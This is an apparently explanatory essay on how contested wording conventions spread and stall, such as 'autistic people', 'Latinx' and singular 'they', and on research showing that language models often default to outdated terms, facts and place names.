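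Labov also distinguished changes by whether speakers notice them. The islanders were mostly unaware of their vowels, so that change was "from below" the level of awareness. People notice a change "from above", often because a prestigious group or an institution promotes it. In 1962 Labov asked salespeople in three New York department stores for something on the fourth floor and listened for the "r" in "fourth floor", which New Yorkers had come to regard as correct. At Saks, the most expensive store, 62% pronounced at least some of the r's, compared with 51% at Macy's and 20% at the cheapest store, S. Klein.

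Disputes over terminology are changes from above, because everyone involved can hear the difference between "autistic people" and "people with autism". People can adopt such a form overnight or refuse it on principle. The regularities that linguists found in changes from below, such as vowel shifts that speakers don't notice, may therefore not hold for contested terms.

### What a century of speeches in Congress showed

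The age-group method relies on adults keeping their habits, but this assumption is largely false for the meanings of words. In *Semantic change in adults is not primarily a generational phenomenon*, Kamath, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 7.9 million speeches given by members of the US Congress between 1873 and 2010. They knew each speaker's age and used a language model to sort each word's uses into senses. "Articles", for instance, used to mean objects more often than newspaper pieces. They identified 163 senses of 81 words that had clearly become more or less common.

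They then estimated how far older speakers lagged behind younger ones. If people never changed their usage after youth, a speaker 20 years older than another would sound 20 years out of date. The actual lag was about three years. For a few words it was as long as eight years, and for a few others, such as "satellite" in the sense of a dependent country, older members were slightly ahead. Philip Ball, reporting the study in The New World's *Why we need to be more chill about language change*, describes Alben Barkley, later Harry Truman's vice-president, who mostly used "outstanding" to mean "still remaining" until the late 1930s, then switched rather abruptly to using it to mean "excellent".

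This finding makes age gaps a poor guide to how fast a convention is changing. Suppose a newer form is gaining at a growth rate of 0.2 a year and has reached 50% among 40-year-olds. If 60-year-olds lag by three years, they use it 35% of the time. A linguist who assumed that adults never change their usage would read that gap as 20 years of change, and would estimate that the rise from 10% to 90% takes about 146 years, when it actually takes 22. Kamath and colleagues conclude more generally that age differences may understate a change in word meaning and may be visible only briefly.

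The study doesn't overturn the method everywhere. Earlier research on pronunciation mostly supports the idea that adults keep their habits. The researchers acknowledge in McGill University's *Analysis of more than a century's worth of political speeches challenges theory* (2025) that members of Congress are an unusual group, and many members have younger staff who write their speeches. Most of the words, such as "articles" and "coaches", were uncontroversial, so older members had no reason to resist. Still, the letters that Nevalainen describes support the study's finding. Of ten people whose correspondence survives from several decades around 1600, seven moved from "-th" to "-s" along at least part of an S-curve during their own lives.

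If a survey shows that young people favour a term and older people oppose it, a model should treat this as weak evidence that the term will prevail when the older people die. The older people may adopt the term within a few years, or the young may drop it.

### Why early figures reveal so little about the end

The formula above assumes that the newer form will eventually reach 100%, but many forms don't. Multiplying the right-hand side by a ceiling L, the share at which the change levels off, allows for this. When the share is far below the ceiling, growth depends almost entirely on k and hardly at all on L.

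The table compares two invented changes that both start at 1%. One has a growth rate of 0.2 a year and goes to completion. The other has a growth rate of 0.23 and stalls at 20%.

| Year | Change that completes | Change that stalls at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 15 | 17% | 12% |
| 20 | 36% | 17% |
| 30 | 80% | 20% |

For the first ten years, nobody could tell these changes apart, and the one that later fails looks slightly stronger. Even at year 15, a difference between 12% and 17% could easily come from the choice of newspapers or the wording of a survey.

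*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that this problem affects S-curves in every field. Early data help to estimate the growth rate, but estimating the ceiling requires data from after the midpoint. Forecasters who fit a curve too early tend to place the midpoint close to the present. For example, a paper published in July 2020 forecast a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, but a year later the real number was more than ten times as high.

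The early users of a form may also differ from everyone else. If activists and academics take up a term first, its growth among them is no evidence of how bus drivers will react, and fitting a curve to the early data cannot supply that missing information. Sandberg and colleagues warn that a neat fit in such cases gives only "spurious certainty".

In the project *Predictability of language change*, Julie Nijs and Freek Van de Velde tested the curve on 15 changes in Dutch magazines between 1850 and 1999. They hid the first, middle or last five decades and checked how well a curve fitted to the rest could reconstruct them. The middle was easier to reconstruct than the beginning or the end, but a model in the middle of a transition would have to predict the end. The test was also easy because the researchers chose changes they already knew had taken place.

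Some changes spread for a while and then reverse. In the 16th century English speakers increasingly used "do" in plain statements, such as the unemphatic "they do go", but the habit declined from the early 17th century. One explanation is that James I brought his court from Scotland to London in 1603, and Scots rarely used "do" this way. If that is right, nobody could have predicted the decline from earlier usage alone. Similarly, "you was" spread in the 18th century until grammarians condemned it. Nevalainen quotes the linguist David Denison's view that complete S-curves are probably outnumbered by partial ones.

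*Superset grammars and failed changes* (Lassiter and Truswell, 2023) gives a reason to doubt that the better form wins. Charles Yang's theory of how children learn grammar implies that a grammar on the rise is "unstoppable" if it can handle more of the sentences people hear than its rivals can. The paper describes a 14th-century grammar from northern England that could handle 73% of the clauses in the sample, against 50 to 64% for its rivals. That grammar seems to have vanished by the late 15th century, though few long northern texts survive to show what happened.

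When more than two terms compete, even the current leader may lose. Canadians used to call a long upholstered seat a "chesterfield". *Symmetry and Universality in Language Change* (2015) notes that "sofa" looked like the most probable replacement, judging by usage among older speakers, but "couch" grew faster and won. "Latinx" also has several competitors, including "Latine".

### What institutions add

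Amato, Lacasa and colleagues (2018), in *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language*, measured how much faster a change goes when an institution backs it. They used Google's collection of digitised books to follow 2,541 changes in English and Spanish between 1800 and 2008, and sorted them into three groups:

- For 23 Spanish words, the Royal Spanish Academy ordered a new spelling, such as "cuando" for "quando".
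- For 900 words, American dictionaries and newspapers promoted a spelling such as "center" without being able to impose it.
- The other 1,618 changed without an institution taking sides. Most were Spanish verbs with two equivalent endings, and 46 were American expressions that replaced British ones, such as "garbage" for "rubbish".

Their model has two main quantities. A fraction c of writers is committed to one form whatever happens. Of the rest, a fraction γ follows the institution each year, and everyone else copies the current mix of forms. If the institution backs the newer form and the committed writers hold on to the old one, the newer form's share n changes from one year to the next as follows:

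n(t + 1) = (1 − c)(1 − γ) n(t) + (1 − c) γ

The best fit for γ was 0.2 under the Academy, 0.02 for the American spellings, and close to zero with no institution taking sides. With these values in the equation, a spelling backed by the Academy climbs from 42%, its average share at the time of the reform, to 80% in about five years, while an American spelling takes about 70 years to get from 50% to 80%. Unaided change can be slower still. The Spanish verb ending "-ra" took two centuries to go from roughly 20% to 80%.

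The Academy may not deserve all the credit, because on average 42% of printed uses already had the new spelling when it acted. It may have been good at backing forms that were spreading anyway. Authorities can also fail to change spelling. Theodore Roosevelt ordered simplified spellings for US government documents in 1906, but Congress objected and he withdrew the order within months.

Amato and colleagues say they included only changes that occurred and did not try to predict which forms were at risk. Their results help estimate how long a change will take if it succeeds, but not whether it will succeed. Spelling is also a mild case, since few readers take offence at "center".

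The way a new convention first grows can show whether an institution is behind it. *Extracting information from S-curves of language change* (2014) finds that outside pressure produces an abrupt start, while a change that spreads from person to person starts smoothly. An abrupt start would look like "mpox" suddenly appearing in a newspaper archive in late 2022. A model can use this difference to work out why a form is growing, and then consider whether the pressure is likely to last.

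### When a committed minority is large enough

Campaigners for a newer form often start as a small minority. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how large such a minority has to be to change a convention. They recruited 194 people online and put them into 10 groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Both people earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name.

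The researchers then added people who had secretly agreed to always use the same new name. In the five groups where these people made up less than 25% of the group, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25 to 31%, between 72% and 100% of the other members were using it at the end. In one pair of groups, a single additional person made the difference between failure and success.

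A term with a 25% share of usage has not necessarily passed the point of no return. In the experiment, 25% was the share of people who would never abandon their convention, which is much harder to reach than a 25% share of usage. Someone who writes "autistic people" in one article and "people with autism" in the next is not part of such a committed minority.

The participants also had a financial reason to agree and no attachment to the original name, and nobody campaigned to keep it. Centola and colleagues say that 25% isn't a universal value, and cite theories that put the threshold anywhere from 10% to 40%. In their model, a mild bias towards the established form raises the threshold only slightly. But they did not test what happens when a second committed group defends the old form, as normally happens in a dispute over words.

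The two studies differ on whether a threshold exists at all. Amato and colleagues fitted unaided changes with committed fractions of between 0.2% and 2%, far below a quarter. Their writers copy forms in proportion to how common they are, so a tiny group that never wavers gradually wins. Centola's participants chose whatever seemed most likely to match their partner, and so stuck with the majority until the minority was large. A newspaper with a house style behaves more like Centola's participants, because it has to pick one form. Individual writers who vary their wording behave more like Amato's. A contested term probably spreads in both ways at once, which makes its threshold, if it has one, hard to locate in advance. (The same question arises for groups of AI agents that influence one another's wording.)

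### Five changes compared

Until the 1960s, polite Swedes often avoided "you" and addressed people by title, as in "Would the doctor like some coffee?" The pronoun "ni" was polite in theory, but many people found it condescending. The informal "du" was already spreading when Bror Rexed, the new head of the national medical board, announced in 1967 that he would say "du" to all his staff. Within about a decade, nearly everyone said "du" to nearly everyone, except the royal family. The old system had been awkward for everyone, so it had few committed defenders. It may have been a case of what Bicchieri calls pluralistic ignorance, with each person assuming the others wanted it.

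"Ms." took much longer. A Massachusetts newspaper, the *Springfield Republican*, suggested it in 1901 for addressing a woman whose marital status the writer didn't know. Almost nobody took it up, and an observer in 1950 would have had good reason to call it a failure. Sheila Michaels, a civil rights worker, came across it in 1961 and began to promote it, and feminists launched a magazine called *Ms.* a decade later. The US Government Printing Office accepted the title in 1972, but *The New York Times* didn't accept it until 1986.

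Singular "they" involves two changes. English speakers have used it since the 14th century for an unspecified person, as in "someone left their coat", despite two centuries of objections from grammarians. Using it for a named person who is neither a man nor a woman is recent. The AP allowed this in limited cases in 2017, and Merriam-Webster's dictionary and the American Psychological Association accepted it in 2019. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who knew someone with gender-neutral pronouns rose from 18% in 2018 to 26% in 2021. Contact was increasing, as an S-curve requires, but the share who said they would be comfortable using such pronouns stayed at about half.

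Swedish "hen", a gender-neutral alternative to "han" (he) and "hon" (she), was also dormant for decades. A newspaper writer proposed it in 1966, a children's book that used it set off a national argument in 2012, and the Swedish Academy put it in its word list in 2015. Marie Gustafsson Sendén and colleagues reported that most Swedes disliked the word in 2012 but that attitudes had become clearly more positive by 2014. Use also rose, though less than approval did. A convention that levels off at a low share hasn't always failed. Supporters of "hen" mostly wanted to add a pronoun, so it could succeed completely and still account for a tiny share of all pronouns. The relevant measure is how often people choose it when someone's gender is unknown or is neither male nor female.

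Universities, companies and politicians took up "Latinx" in the 2010s, and Merriam-Webster added it in 2018. According to Pew, 23% of Hispanic adults in the United States had heard of it in 2019 and 3% used it. By 2023, 47% had heard of it and 4% used it, so usage among those who knew the word had fallen from about 13% to 9%. The share of those who knew it who thought people should not use it for the Hispanic population rose from 65% to 75%. LULAC, a large Latino civil rights organisation, told its staff to stop using it in 2021.

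If a model had counted only university web pages around 2018, its data would have shown a clear S-curve for "Latinx". Sandberg and colleagues warn about this situation, in which the early users are a distinct group. It also limits what we can infer from Amato's results, since a university can change its own pages but has little influence over how families describe themselves.

### Which signs deserve weight

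The best-supported sign that the newer form will prevail is that it has already passed the midpoint and is still rising. By then the data give some indication of where its use will level off. This sign is useful, but most observers could also guess the winner by then.

Early on, a better sign that a convention will prevail is its use outside the group that started the change. For a term that names people, the most important outsiders are the ordinary members of the group it names. "Latinx" was still spreading in institutions when it had failed to catch on among ordinary Latinos, which a survey could have detected in 2019. The evidence for this test is a handful of cases, but the test fits the mathematical point about distinct early users.

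An institution's backing for a convention matters if writers have to follow the institution's rules. A stylebook, a journal's rules or a health service's guidance can change the writing it governs within a few years, whatever the general public thinks. A forecast should therefore specify the setting, because "autistic people" could become standard in NHS leaflets and remain a minority form in American medical journals.

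A steady rise is a better sign than a spike that a convention will prevail. *The Road to Success* (2018) tracked new words in online communities and found that successful ones, such as "idk" for "I don't know", spread steadily, while unsuccessful ones either stayed flat or peaked and then dropped. However, the study defined success by comparing a word's spread in its first and last six months, so the pattern partly follows from that definition.

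Solving a practical problem may help a form succeed, as it did with "du" and "Ms.", but this is hard to use for prediction because people usually identify the problem after the form has caught on. "Ms." was just as practical during the sixty years before it became popular. "Latinx" also solved a problem, by offering an alternative to the masculine "Latinos" that Spanish uses for mixed groups, yet it has not been widely adopted.

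Nobody has measured how often forecasts for contested terms come true, so any figure for a model's confidence is a judgement. While a form accounts for less than about a fifth of usage, a model has little basis for predicting whether it will prevail. If the form accounts for more than half of usage, has risen for several years in different kinds of writing and is popular with the people it names, odds of perhaps four to one in its favour seem reasonable. It could still lose because of a political shock, a new competitor or a reversal like that of "you was".

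"Autistic people" falls between these cases. English-language surveys and some official guidance favour it, but journals mostly don't. English usage has also changed direction on this question before, in the 1980s. A model could reasonably think the phrase is more likely than not to become standard in British health writing, but it should be less sure about English as a whole.

Shorter forecasts are safer. A form at 50% with a growth rate of 0.2 a year would reach about 60% in two years, and if it stalled immediately it would stay at 50%. A two-year forecast is enough for a clinic that reprints its leaflet every two years, and the model can recheck the figures before the next printing.

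## How out of date are the conventions models use?

A model that answers without checking current figures on usage depends on its training corpus, and much of that text is years old. Temporal staleness is the gap between the period a model's output reflects and the present. Researchers have measured it for facts, medical advice and place names, but hardly at all for contested wording, so any estimate for a term like "autistic people" has to be inferred from those results.

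### Why a model lags behind its own cutoff

Developers usually publish a training cutoff, the date of the latest text they collected. A model with a cutoff of January 2026 may well write the way people wrote several years earlier, though a user could easily take the cutoff to mean that it writes the way people did in that month.

Models use outdated conventions partly because a training corpus mixes text from many years. If writers changed a term in 2022 and the corpus runs from 2008 to 2025, most of its pages on the subject will have the old term. Coverage of the last year or two is also thin, because people go on writing about an event or a new word for years after it appears. Much training text also comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that repeatedly copies a large part of the web, including pages that nobody has edited for years. After the AP began capitalizing "Black" in June 2020,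 for example, later crawls could still collect older articles that had it in lowercase.

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) measured how well various models predict past versions of Wikipedia articles. It used about 5,000 of the most heavily edited articles, as they stood in each month from April 2016 to April 2023. The month whose versions a model predicts best is its effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The same model can have a different effective cutoff for tax law or for news.

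For some models, the effective cutoff matched the official one. Pythia and two similar models had trained on the Pile, a collection whose makers deliberately included Wikipedia from March 2020 three times, and all three models fitted the March 2020 versions of articles best. But RedPajama fitted mid-2019 versions best, even though its training data included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. The researchers searched this data and found that more than 80% of its Wikipedia text predated 2023. Most of the older text had come in through Common Crawl.

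Developers try to limit this problem by removing duplicates from a corpus, but their software has often missed copies that differed slightly. In one case it kept two documents that differed only in their spacing. The makers of the Falcon models' web corpus removed every page from Wikipedia's own site, yet a model trained only on that corpus still matched the Wikipedia of about January 2020, because other websites had copied the articles. Removing duplicates can also make a model's effective cutoff earlier, as happened when developers removed them from the Pile and lost the extra copies of the 2020 Wikipedia.

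Model size made little difference, since small and large versions of Pythia had the same estimated effective cutoff month. All these models are now several generations old. Cheng and colleagues could explain the mismatches only because the developers had published their training data. When the training data is secret, an outsider can sometimes estimate the effective cutoff but can't trace what caused it.

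A model's own answer about its training cutoff isn't reliable either. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that several models had more than one partial cutoff, possibly because each stage of training used text from a different period. It also warns that models can state a cutoff that is too early while inventing events from long after it. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) cites a user's complaint from September 2025 that Google's Nano Banana treated December 2024 as the future, though the model's documented cutoff was June 2025.

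### Knowing the newer answer and giving the older one

A model trained on an old corpus might never have learned a newer form, but a model can also learn the newer form and still not use it.

*Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2, which had a cutoff of September 2022, on about 20,000 questions whose answers had changed at least four times since 2000. When the questions didn't mention a date, the model's answers best matched the facts of 2019. The researchers then trained it a little further on questions with the answers for 2022, choosing mostly questions it already had some chance of getting right. On other questions, its score for 2022 rose by up to 62% in relative terms. The extra training could not have taught it those answers, so it must have already learned many of them but been giving older ones.

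Ordinary post-training didn't fix this. Zhao and colleagues also tested the ChatGPT of the time, and its answers also matched the correct answers from earlier years better than the current ones.

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) measures the same failure in four open-weight models, counting only cases where the model could produce the newer fact when given a date. In 4 to 10% of those cases, the model still preferred the older fact. The smallest model had the lowest rate, so the problem isn't simply that small models are weak.

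A model could rely too much on older material, which Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) call "nostalgia bias" in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, or overemphasize new material, which they call "neophilia bias". They asked 30 models forecasting questions about periods before each model's release, such as what a president's approval rating would be on a certain day. A model showed nostalgia if it did significantly better on older questions than on those from the last 20 months before its release, and neophilia if it did significantly worse. Nostalgia was the most common result and neophilia the least common.

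That comparison exaggerates nostalgia somewhat. Zhu and colleagues counted back from each model's release date, but developers stop collecting text some time before release, so some of the most recent questions were about events after the model's training text ended. Older questions may also have been easier. The more convincing evidence of nostalgia is that the advantage grew the further back the questions went, which a few missing months of recent text would not explain.

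Both biases concern knowledge of events, and nobody has shown that they extend to the same model's choice of words. Post-training might affect word choice more than knowledge of events, because a person rating two drafts can notice an outdated word like "fireman" without looking anything up.

### What a five-year lag does to wording

Suppose a newer form follows the logistic curve with a growth rate of 0.2 a year and has just reached 50% among human writers. A model whose wording is five years behind them would use it at the rate of five years ago:

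1 / (1 + e^(0.2 × 5)) = 1 / (1 + 2.72) ≈ 27%

The lag divides the odds of the newer form by 2.72 at every point on the curve, but the effect on that form's share depends on how far the change has progressed and how fast it is happening. The table also includes a faster change, with a growth rate of 0.5.

| Newer form's share among people now | Share in a model five years behind, growth rate 0.2 | Share in a model five years behind, growth rate 0.5 |
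|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 1% |
| 50% | 27% | 8% |
| 73% | 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 77% | 42% |

A model's lag behind current usage hardly matters early in a slow change, because almost everyone still uses the established form. It does the most damage midway through a transition, when readers are most likely to care which form is used. An out-of-date model does worst on fast changes, including those an institution orders on a single day.

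A real corpus contains text from many dates, but this makes little difference to the estimate. If the text on a subject were spread evenly over the ten years up to the midpoint of the change, the newer form's average share would be about 28%, almost the same as in text from exactly five years before the midpoint.

A model also may not reproduce those shares in its output. When asked for a leaflet, it may pick the more likely wording nearly every time. A model trained on a corpus with 27% "autistic people" would then almost never use the phrase in its leaflets. It would switch suddenly, and only when the newer phrase's share of its corpus passed 50%, by which time 73% of human writers would be using it.

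The five-year gap is an illustration, but a gap of about that size can easily occur. If a model's effective cutoff is two years before its stated one, the developer releases it six months after the stated cutoff, and a hospital then uses it for eighteen months, its wording is four years old by the end.

A model's usage can be out of date even when it chooses the newer term. A model that reflects institutional writing from 2019, for instance, could use "Latinx" more than people do now. A model that writes "mpox" for an American agency in 2026 may only be following the agency's usage from 2023.

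### Medicine and software

Researchers can't easily tell whether a model's wording is out of date while people still disagree about that wording. They can check this for medical evidence and software, where correct answers can be dated.

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested eight models on MedChangeQA, a set of 512 medical questions on which the verdict had changed. The questions came from reviews by Cochrane, which pools medical research and revises its conclusions when new trials appear. In 2011, for example, one review called for more research on whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 the conclusion was that they may help, though perhaps only a little. The researchers asked each model whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient.

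The models gave the outdated verdict 32 to 41% of the time. With three possible verdicts, random guessing would pick the outdated one 33% of the time. Two of the eight models, Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2, matched the latest verdicts better than the old ones. The results show that the models were poor at these questions, but are only weak evidence that they preferred old answers.

The same paper has stronger evidence. OLMo's developers publish its training corpus, so Vladika and colleagues could count how often the title of each Cochrane review appeared in it. The counts fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest, presumably because websites and later studies had more time to mention the older ones. On a larger set of 16,501 questions, the models' average score was lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before. Their cutoffs were in 2023, so their training data could have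 included the answers to most of the questions they got wrong.

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 721 multiple-choice questions built from clinical guidelines that a professional body had revised. The options were the current recommendation, an outdated one, two plausible answers that were never right, and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time, the outdated one 15%, and the two that were never right 3% between them. So when GPT-5 was wrong, it was usually repeating advice that had once been right. Random errors would have fallen on the two never-right options twice as often as on the outdated one.

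Accuracy declined gradually as guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the models' cutoffs. Like Vladika, Guan and colleagues suggest this is because older guidelines have had more time to be cited.

When asked what an earlier guideline had recommended, though, the models were 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on current guidelines. So a model may write dated prose by default and still do badly when an editor asks for the terminology of 2012, because it has learned old conventions without reliably learning when they applied.

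Software has a formal way of retiring conventions. When the maintainers of a code library want programmers to stop using a command, they declare it "deprecated". The command still works, but they often remove it later. For example, pandas, a popular library for handling tables of data, deprecated its `append` command for tables in 2022 and removed it in 2023, but years of tutorials and forum answers still recommend it.

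*LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024) tested how models complete unfinished code and found that all of them had problems with deprecated commands. How often they used one depended partly on the surrounding code, probably because a file full of old commands resembles the old files in their training data. A model could likewise use outdated conventions when a clinic asks it to extend a leaflet from 2014.

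The study is from 2024, and it probably overstates how many deprecated commands now survive in finished work, because current coding agents can run a program, read the warning and correct the command. No warning appears when a leaflet uses a dated term, so the clinic finds out only if a reader objects.

### Current models and a country's new map

The best evidence on current models comes from Vietnam's change of official place names. On 1 July 2025 the country merged its 63 provinces into 34, abolished its districts and replaced about 10,000 communes and wards with 3,321. Every postal address lost at least its district. People in what was Bình Dương province now live in Ho Chi Minh City.

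*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on the new map. One set of questions gave an old address in a province that had since merged into one with a different name, and asked which province the address was in. The researchers asked each question plainly, then with the words "as of" and a recent month, then explicitly mentioning the reform. They counted a model as knowing about the reform if it gave the new province at least half the time when the question mentioned the reform.

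At least 20 models passed, including GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. But 14 of the 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers to the plain questions. Adding only the date raised the figure to as much as 100%. Without any cue, Claude Opus 5.5 did much better than most but got only 41 of 80 right.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 2, which was released more than two years before these models. The pattern here is also far stronger than the 4 to 10% in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, perhaps because that study tested a different kind of fact. It tested who held various public offices, and a change of office holder usually gets plenty of news coverage. When a Vietnamese commune changes province, hardly anyone writes about it, and decades of text give the old address.

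Some of the failures are less serious than they look. The plain questions named the old province, so a model could reasonably have thought that the user wanted an answer based on the old map. The 11% also excludes answers that gave both names, which could be helpful. But the 14 models gave only the old name in 14% to 100% of their answers, depending on the model, and a user who received one of those answers had no way of knowing that it was out of date.

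The models did better when the question was about the province itself. GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 were asked which province the territory of Bình Dương now belongs to, and the same for the 28 other provinces that had been merged into differently named ones. They gave the right successor every time, without a date in the question. So they could give the new name when asked for it, but often failed to use it when the topic was somebody's address. Similarly, a model could explain accurately that many autistic adults prefer "autistic people" and then write "people with autism" in a leaflet.

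Models know little about the period just before their cutoff, as tests of their vocabulary show. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) collected 4,271 new Korean words, dated each by its first known use, and asked 21 models to define some of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, with a cutoff of February 2026, correctly defined 57.5% of the words from before its cutoff and 19.5% of the later ones. It could work out some of the later words from their parts, and some may be older than their first known use. Of five models analyzed more closely, each could define only 13 to 30% of the words from its own cutoff year.

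Kim and colleagues tested whether models understand new words. A single sentence showing the word in use raised the commercial models' accuracy by 17 to 20 percentage points. A model could understand a new word without ever using it unprompted, but it will seldom use one it can't define.

### Tests on gendered language

Two studies by overlapping teams, both led by the computer scientist Jules Watson, looked directly at contested wording. At first sight their results conflict.

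*Do language models practice what they preach?* tested nine models, the newest of which was the smallest Llama 3.1. The researchers gave each model sentences with a gap, such as one about Hayden leaving a computer on, and measured the probability it assigned to "their", "his" and "her". Some prompts told the model to use "correct" or "natural" language, and others told it to sound "progressive" or "conservative". The researchers then checked which political instruction gave results closest to those for "correct" and similar words.

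For singular "they", the models' "correct" language was closer to conservative than to progressive language. The researchers left two of the nine models out of this comparison because they did not use "they" more when told to sound progressive. The results were mixed for job titles and similar nouns, such as "congressperson" as opposed to "congresswoman" and "congressman". When the researchers replaced the political labels with attitudes, such as wanting to be inclusive or to follow traditional values, "correct" language was closer to the conservative attitudes in almost every case.

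Half of the 40 names in the sentences were typical of one gender, and most English speakers, whatever their politics, would write "her computer" about a woman with a typical woman's name. A model will therefore land near "conservative" on this measure just by following majority usage. The finding still matters to people who ask a model to correct their grammar, because the models treated the newer form as a political choice and the older one as correct.

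The same paper found that the models' wording depended on how much attention the prompt drew to it. The GPT and Llama models generally used gender-neutral forms more often when the prompt mentioned that there was a choice, and much more often when it said that Hayden uses "they". Their habits showed more clearly when the prompt left a gap in a sentence without commenting on the wording.

In *Analyzing values about gendered language reform in LLMs’ revisions*, Watson, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 527 sentences from people's "About Me" pages, each containing a title such as "fireman", and made three versions of each, with the masculine, feminine and neutral title. They asked four post-trained models, GPT-4o and three smaller ones, to revise each version for a friend, whose gender they indicated in nine different ways, for a total of 14,229 prompts.

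All four models changed gendered titles more often than neutral ones, and mostly replaced the gendered titles with neutral ones, such as "firefighter". They changed titles more often when the prompt stated the friend's gender or pronouns than when it only used "his" or "her" in passing. In the paper's statistical model, stating the gender multiplied the odds of a change by about 17 for GPT-4o and by about 3 for the others. In one example, a model kept "fireman" for a friend writing "his" page but changed it to "firefighter" for a friend "who uses he/him pronouns", although the two prompts describe the same man.

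The models applied the newer rule unevenly. They treated neutral titles as close to compulsory for nonbinary people but optional for men and women. They were also more likely to remove a feminine title when a sentence was about a stereotypically masculine subject, but no more likely to remove a masculine title when the subject was stereotypically feminine. Watson and colleagues suggest that the training data may still reflect the time when masculine titles were the default for everyone.

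The models' explanations sometimes gave reasons against the newer forms. Inclusiveness or something similar was mentioned in 29% of the explanations for replacing a gendered title, but in only 6% of those for replacing a neutral title, such as "outdoorsperson". Explanations for replacing neutral titles more often described the original as unnatural or nonstandard. A user who reads such an explanation may conclude that the neutral title was a mistake.

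German models may be further behind. Bartl, Murphy and Leavy (2025), in *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs*, had models continue a text about a person or group and checked the gender of the words the models used to refer back to that person or group. In English, the models generally kept to the gender of the original expression, with some bias towards men. In German, the masculine bias was much stronger and overrode every gender-neutral wording the researchers tried. This differs from using an old term, because the models were given the newer form and continued as though it were masculine. A German clinic that edits only the first sentence of a draft could therefore find masculine forms in the second.

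### Why the two English results differ

The two studies of English conflict less than their headlines suggest, partly because they measured different things. To use invented numbers, a model might write "they" for a named person 5% of the time when told to be correct, 4% when told to sound conservative and 30% when told to sound progressive. That would count as a conservative result, but the same model could replace "fireman" with "firefighter" in nearly every draft.

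The two reforms are also at different stages. Campaigns for neutral job titles began more than fifty years ago, and words like "firefighter" are now common in training data. Singular "they" for a named person is recent and still disputed. As the S-curve calculation implies, a model several years out of date would be nearly current on job titles but well behind on "they". The mixed results for job titles in the gap-filling test fit this explanation.

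The tasks also differed. Asking a model to revise a sentence encourages it to make changes, and stating someone's pronouns draws attention to gender. The gap-filling study had already found that drawing attention to gender usually makes neutral forms more likely, so the revision study's results were partly predictable.

Post-training may account for some of the remaining difference. Four of the nine models in the gap-filling study had only learned to predict text, whereas all four in the revision study had gone through post-training. People write and rate the example answers used in post-training shortly before a model's release, so their wording is more recent than most of the corpus. Developers also often want models to sound inclusive. But neither study shows how much post-training contributed. Llama 3.1 appears in both, without post-training in one and with it in the other, but the tasks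 were too different to compare the results. Giving both versions the same prompts would be an easy way to find out.

If post-training does update wording, it probably does so unevenly. Raters often see job titles and are likely to notice a dated one, but few will ever see the name of a Vietnamese commune or a renamed liver disease. Most of the models that Phan and Nguyen tested had already been through post-training, and those that had learned the new map still mostly answered from the old one. A reasonable guess is that post-training brings a few prominent conventions up to date, perhaps even ahead of the public, and leaves thousands of others as old as the training corpus. A user who sees "firefighter" in a draft therefore can't conclude that the rest of its vocabulary is equally recent.

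### What nobody has measured yet

We can't tell from the three gendered-language studies how the leading models of late 2026 write. The most capable model in the two English studies was GPT-4o, released in 2024. Post-training has changed a lot since then, and many models now reason before they answer, which gives them a chance to reconsider a term. The Vietnamese results are a reason not to assume that newer models have stopped using outdated terms, but they concern official names, which apply whether or not people like them.

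The studies also don't measure how many years out of date the models' conventions are. To show that a model is four years behind on singular "they", a study would have to compare the model's output with how often people used it in the same kind of text in each recent year, and find the year that matches. Neither of Watson's studies made that comparison, so a low rate of "they" could mean that a model is out of date or that it reflects current usage quite well.

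This comparison can be made for the autism terms, because Kang and colleagues' counts from online news run from 2010 to 2025. Someone could ask a current model for several hundred short news items about autism, without using either form in the request, and see which year's mix of the two forms the results resemble. News would be a better basis for comparison than books, where the share fell and then partly recovered, so one figure could match two different decades. Repeating the requests with today's date included would show whether the model has learned a more recent convention than the one it uses by default.

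## Do models' word choices change the convention?

Models now help to write some of the news, and people who read a model's wording may start using it themselves. A model that is behind or ahead of current usage could therefore pull usage towards its own. For the same reasons, comparing a model's wording with recent news may not show whether it matches how people write.

### The loop and the evidence it needs

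The suspected loop has four links, and each needs a different kind of evidence:

1. A model favours one form. Researchers can show this by comparing its output with what people write in the same context.
2. People copy the form. They may leave it in a draft the model wrote for them, or pick it up and use it unaided. Evidence of unaided use has to come from language no model wrote, such as unscripted speech.
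3. The copied form enters later training data. Showing this takes estimates of how much new text comes from models and how much of it developers keep.
4. The next model favours the form more strongly. Researchers would have to show that the new text caused this, and not some other change in training.

Models favour certain words. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini finish news sentences and compared the results with the journalists' own endings. In 100,000 English sentences, the model used "emphasize" 5,180 times and the journalists used it 16 times. Verbs with that meaning were among the overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

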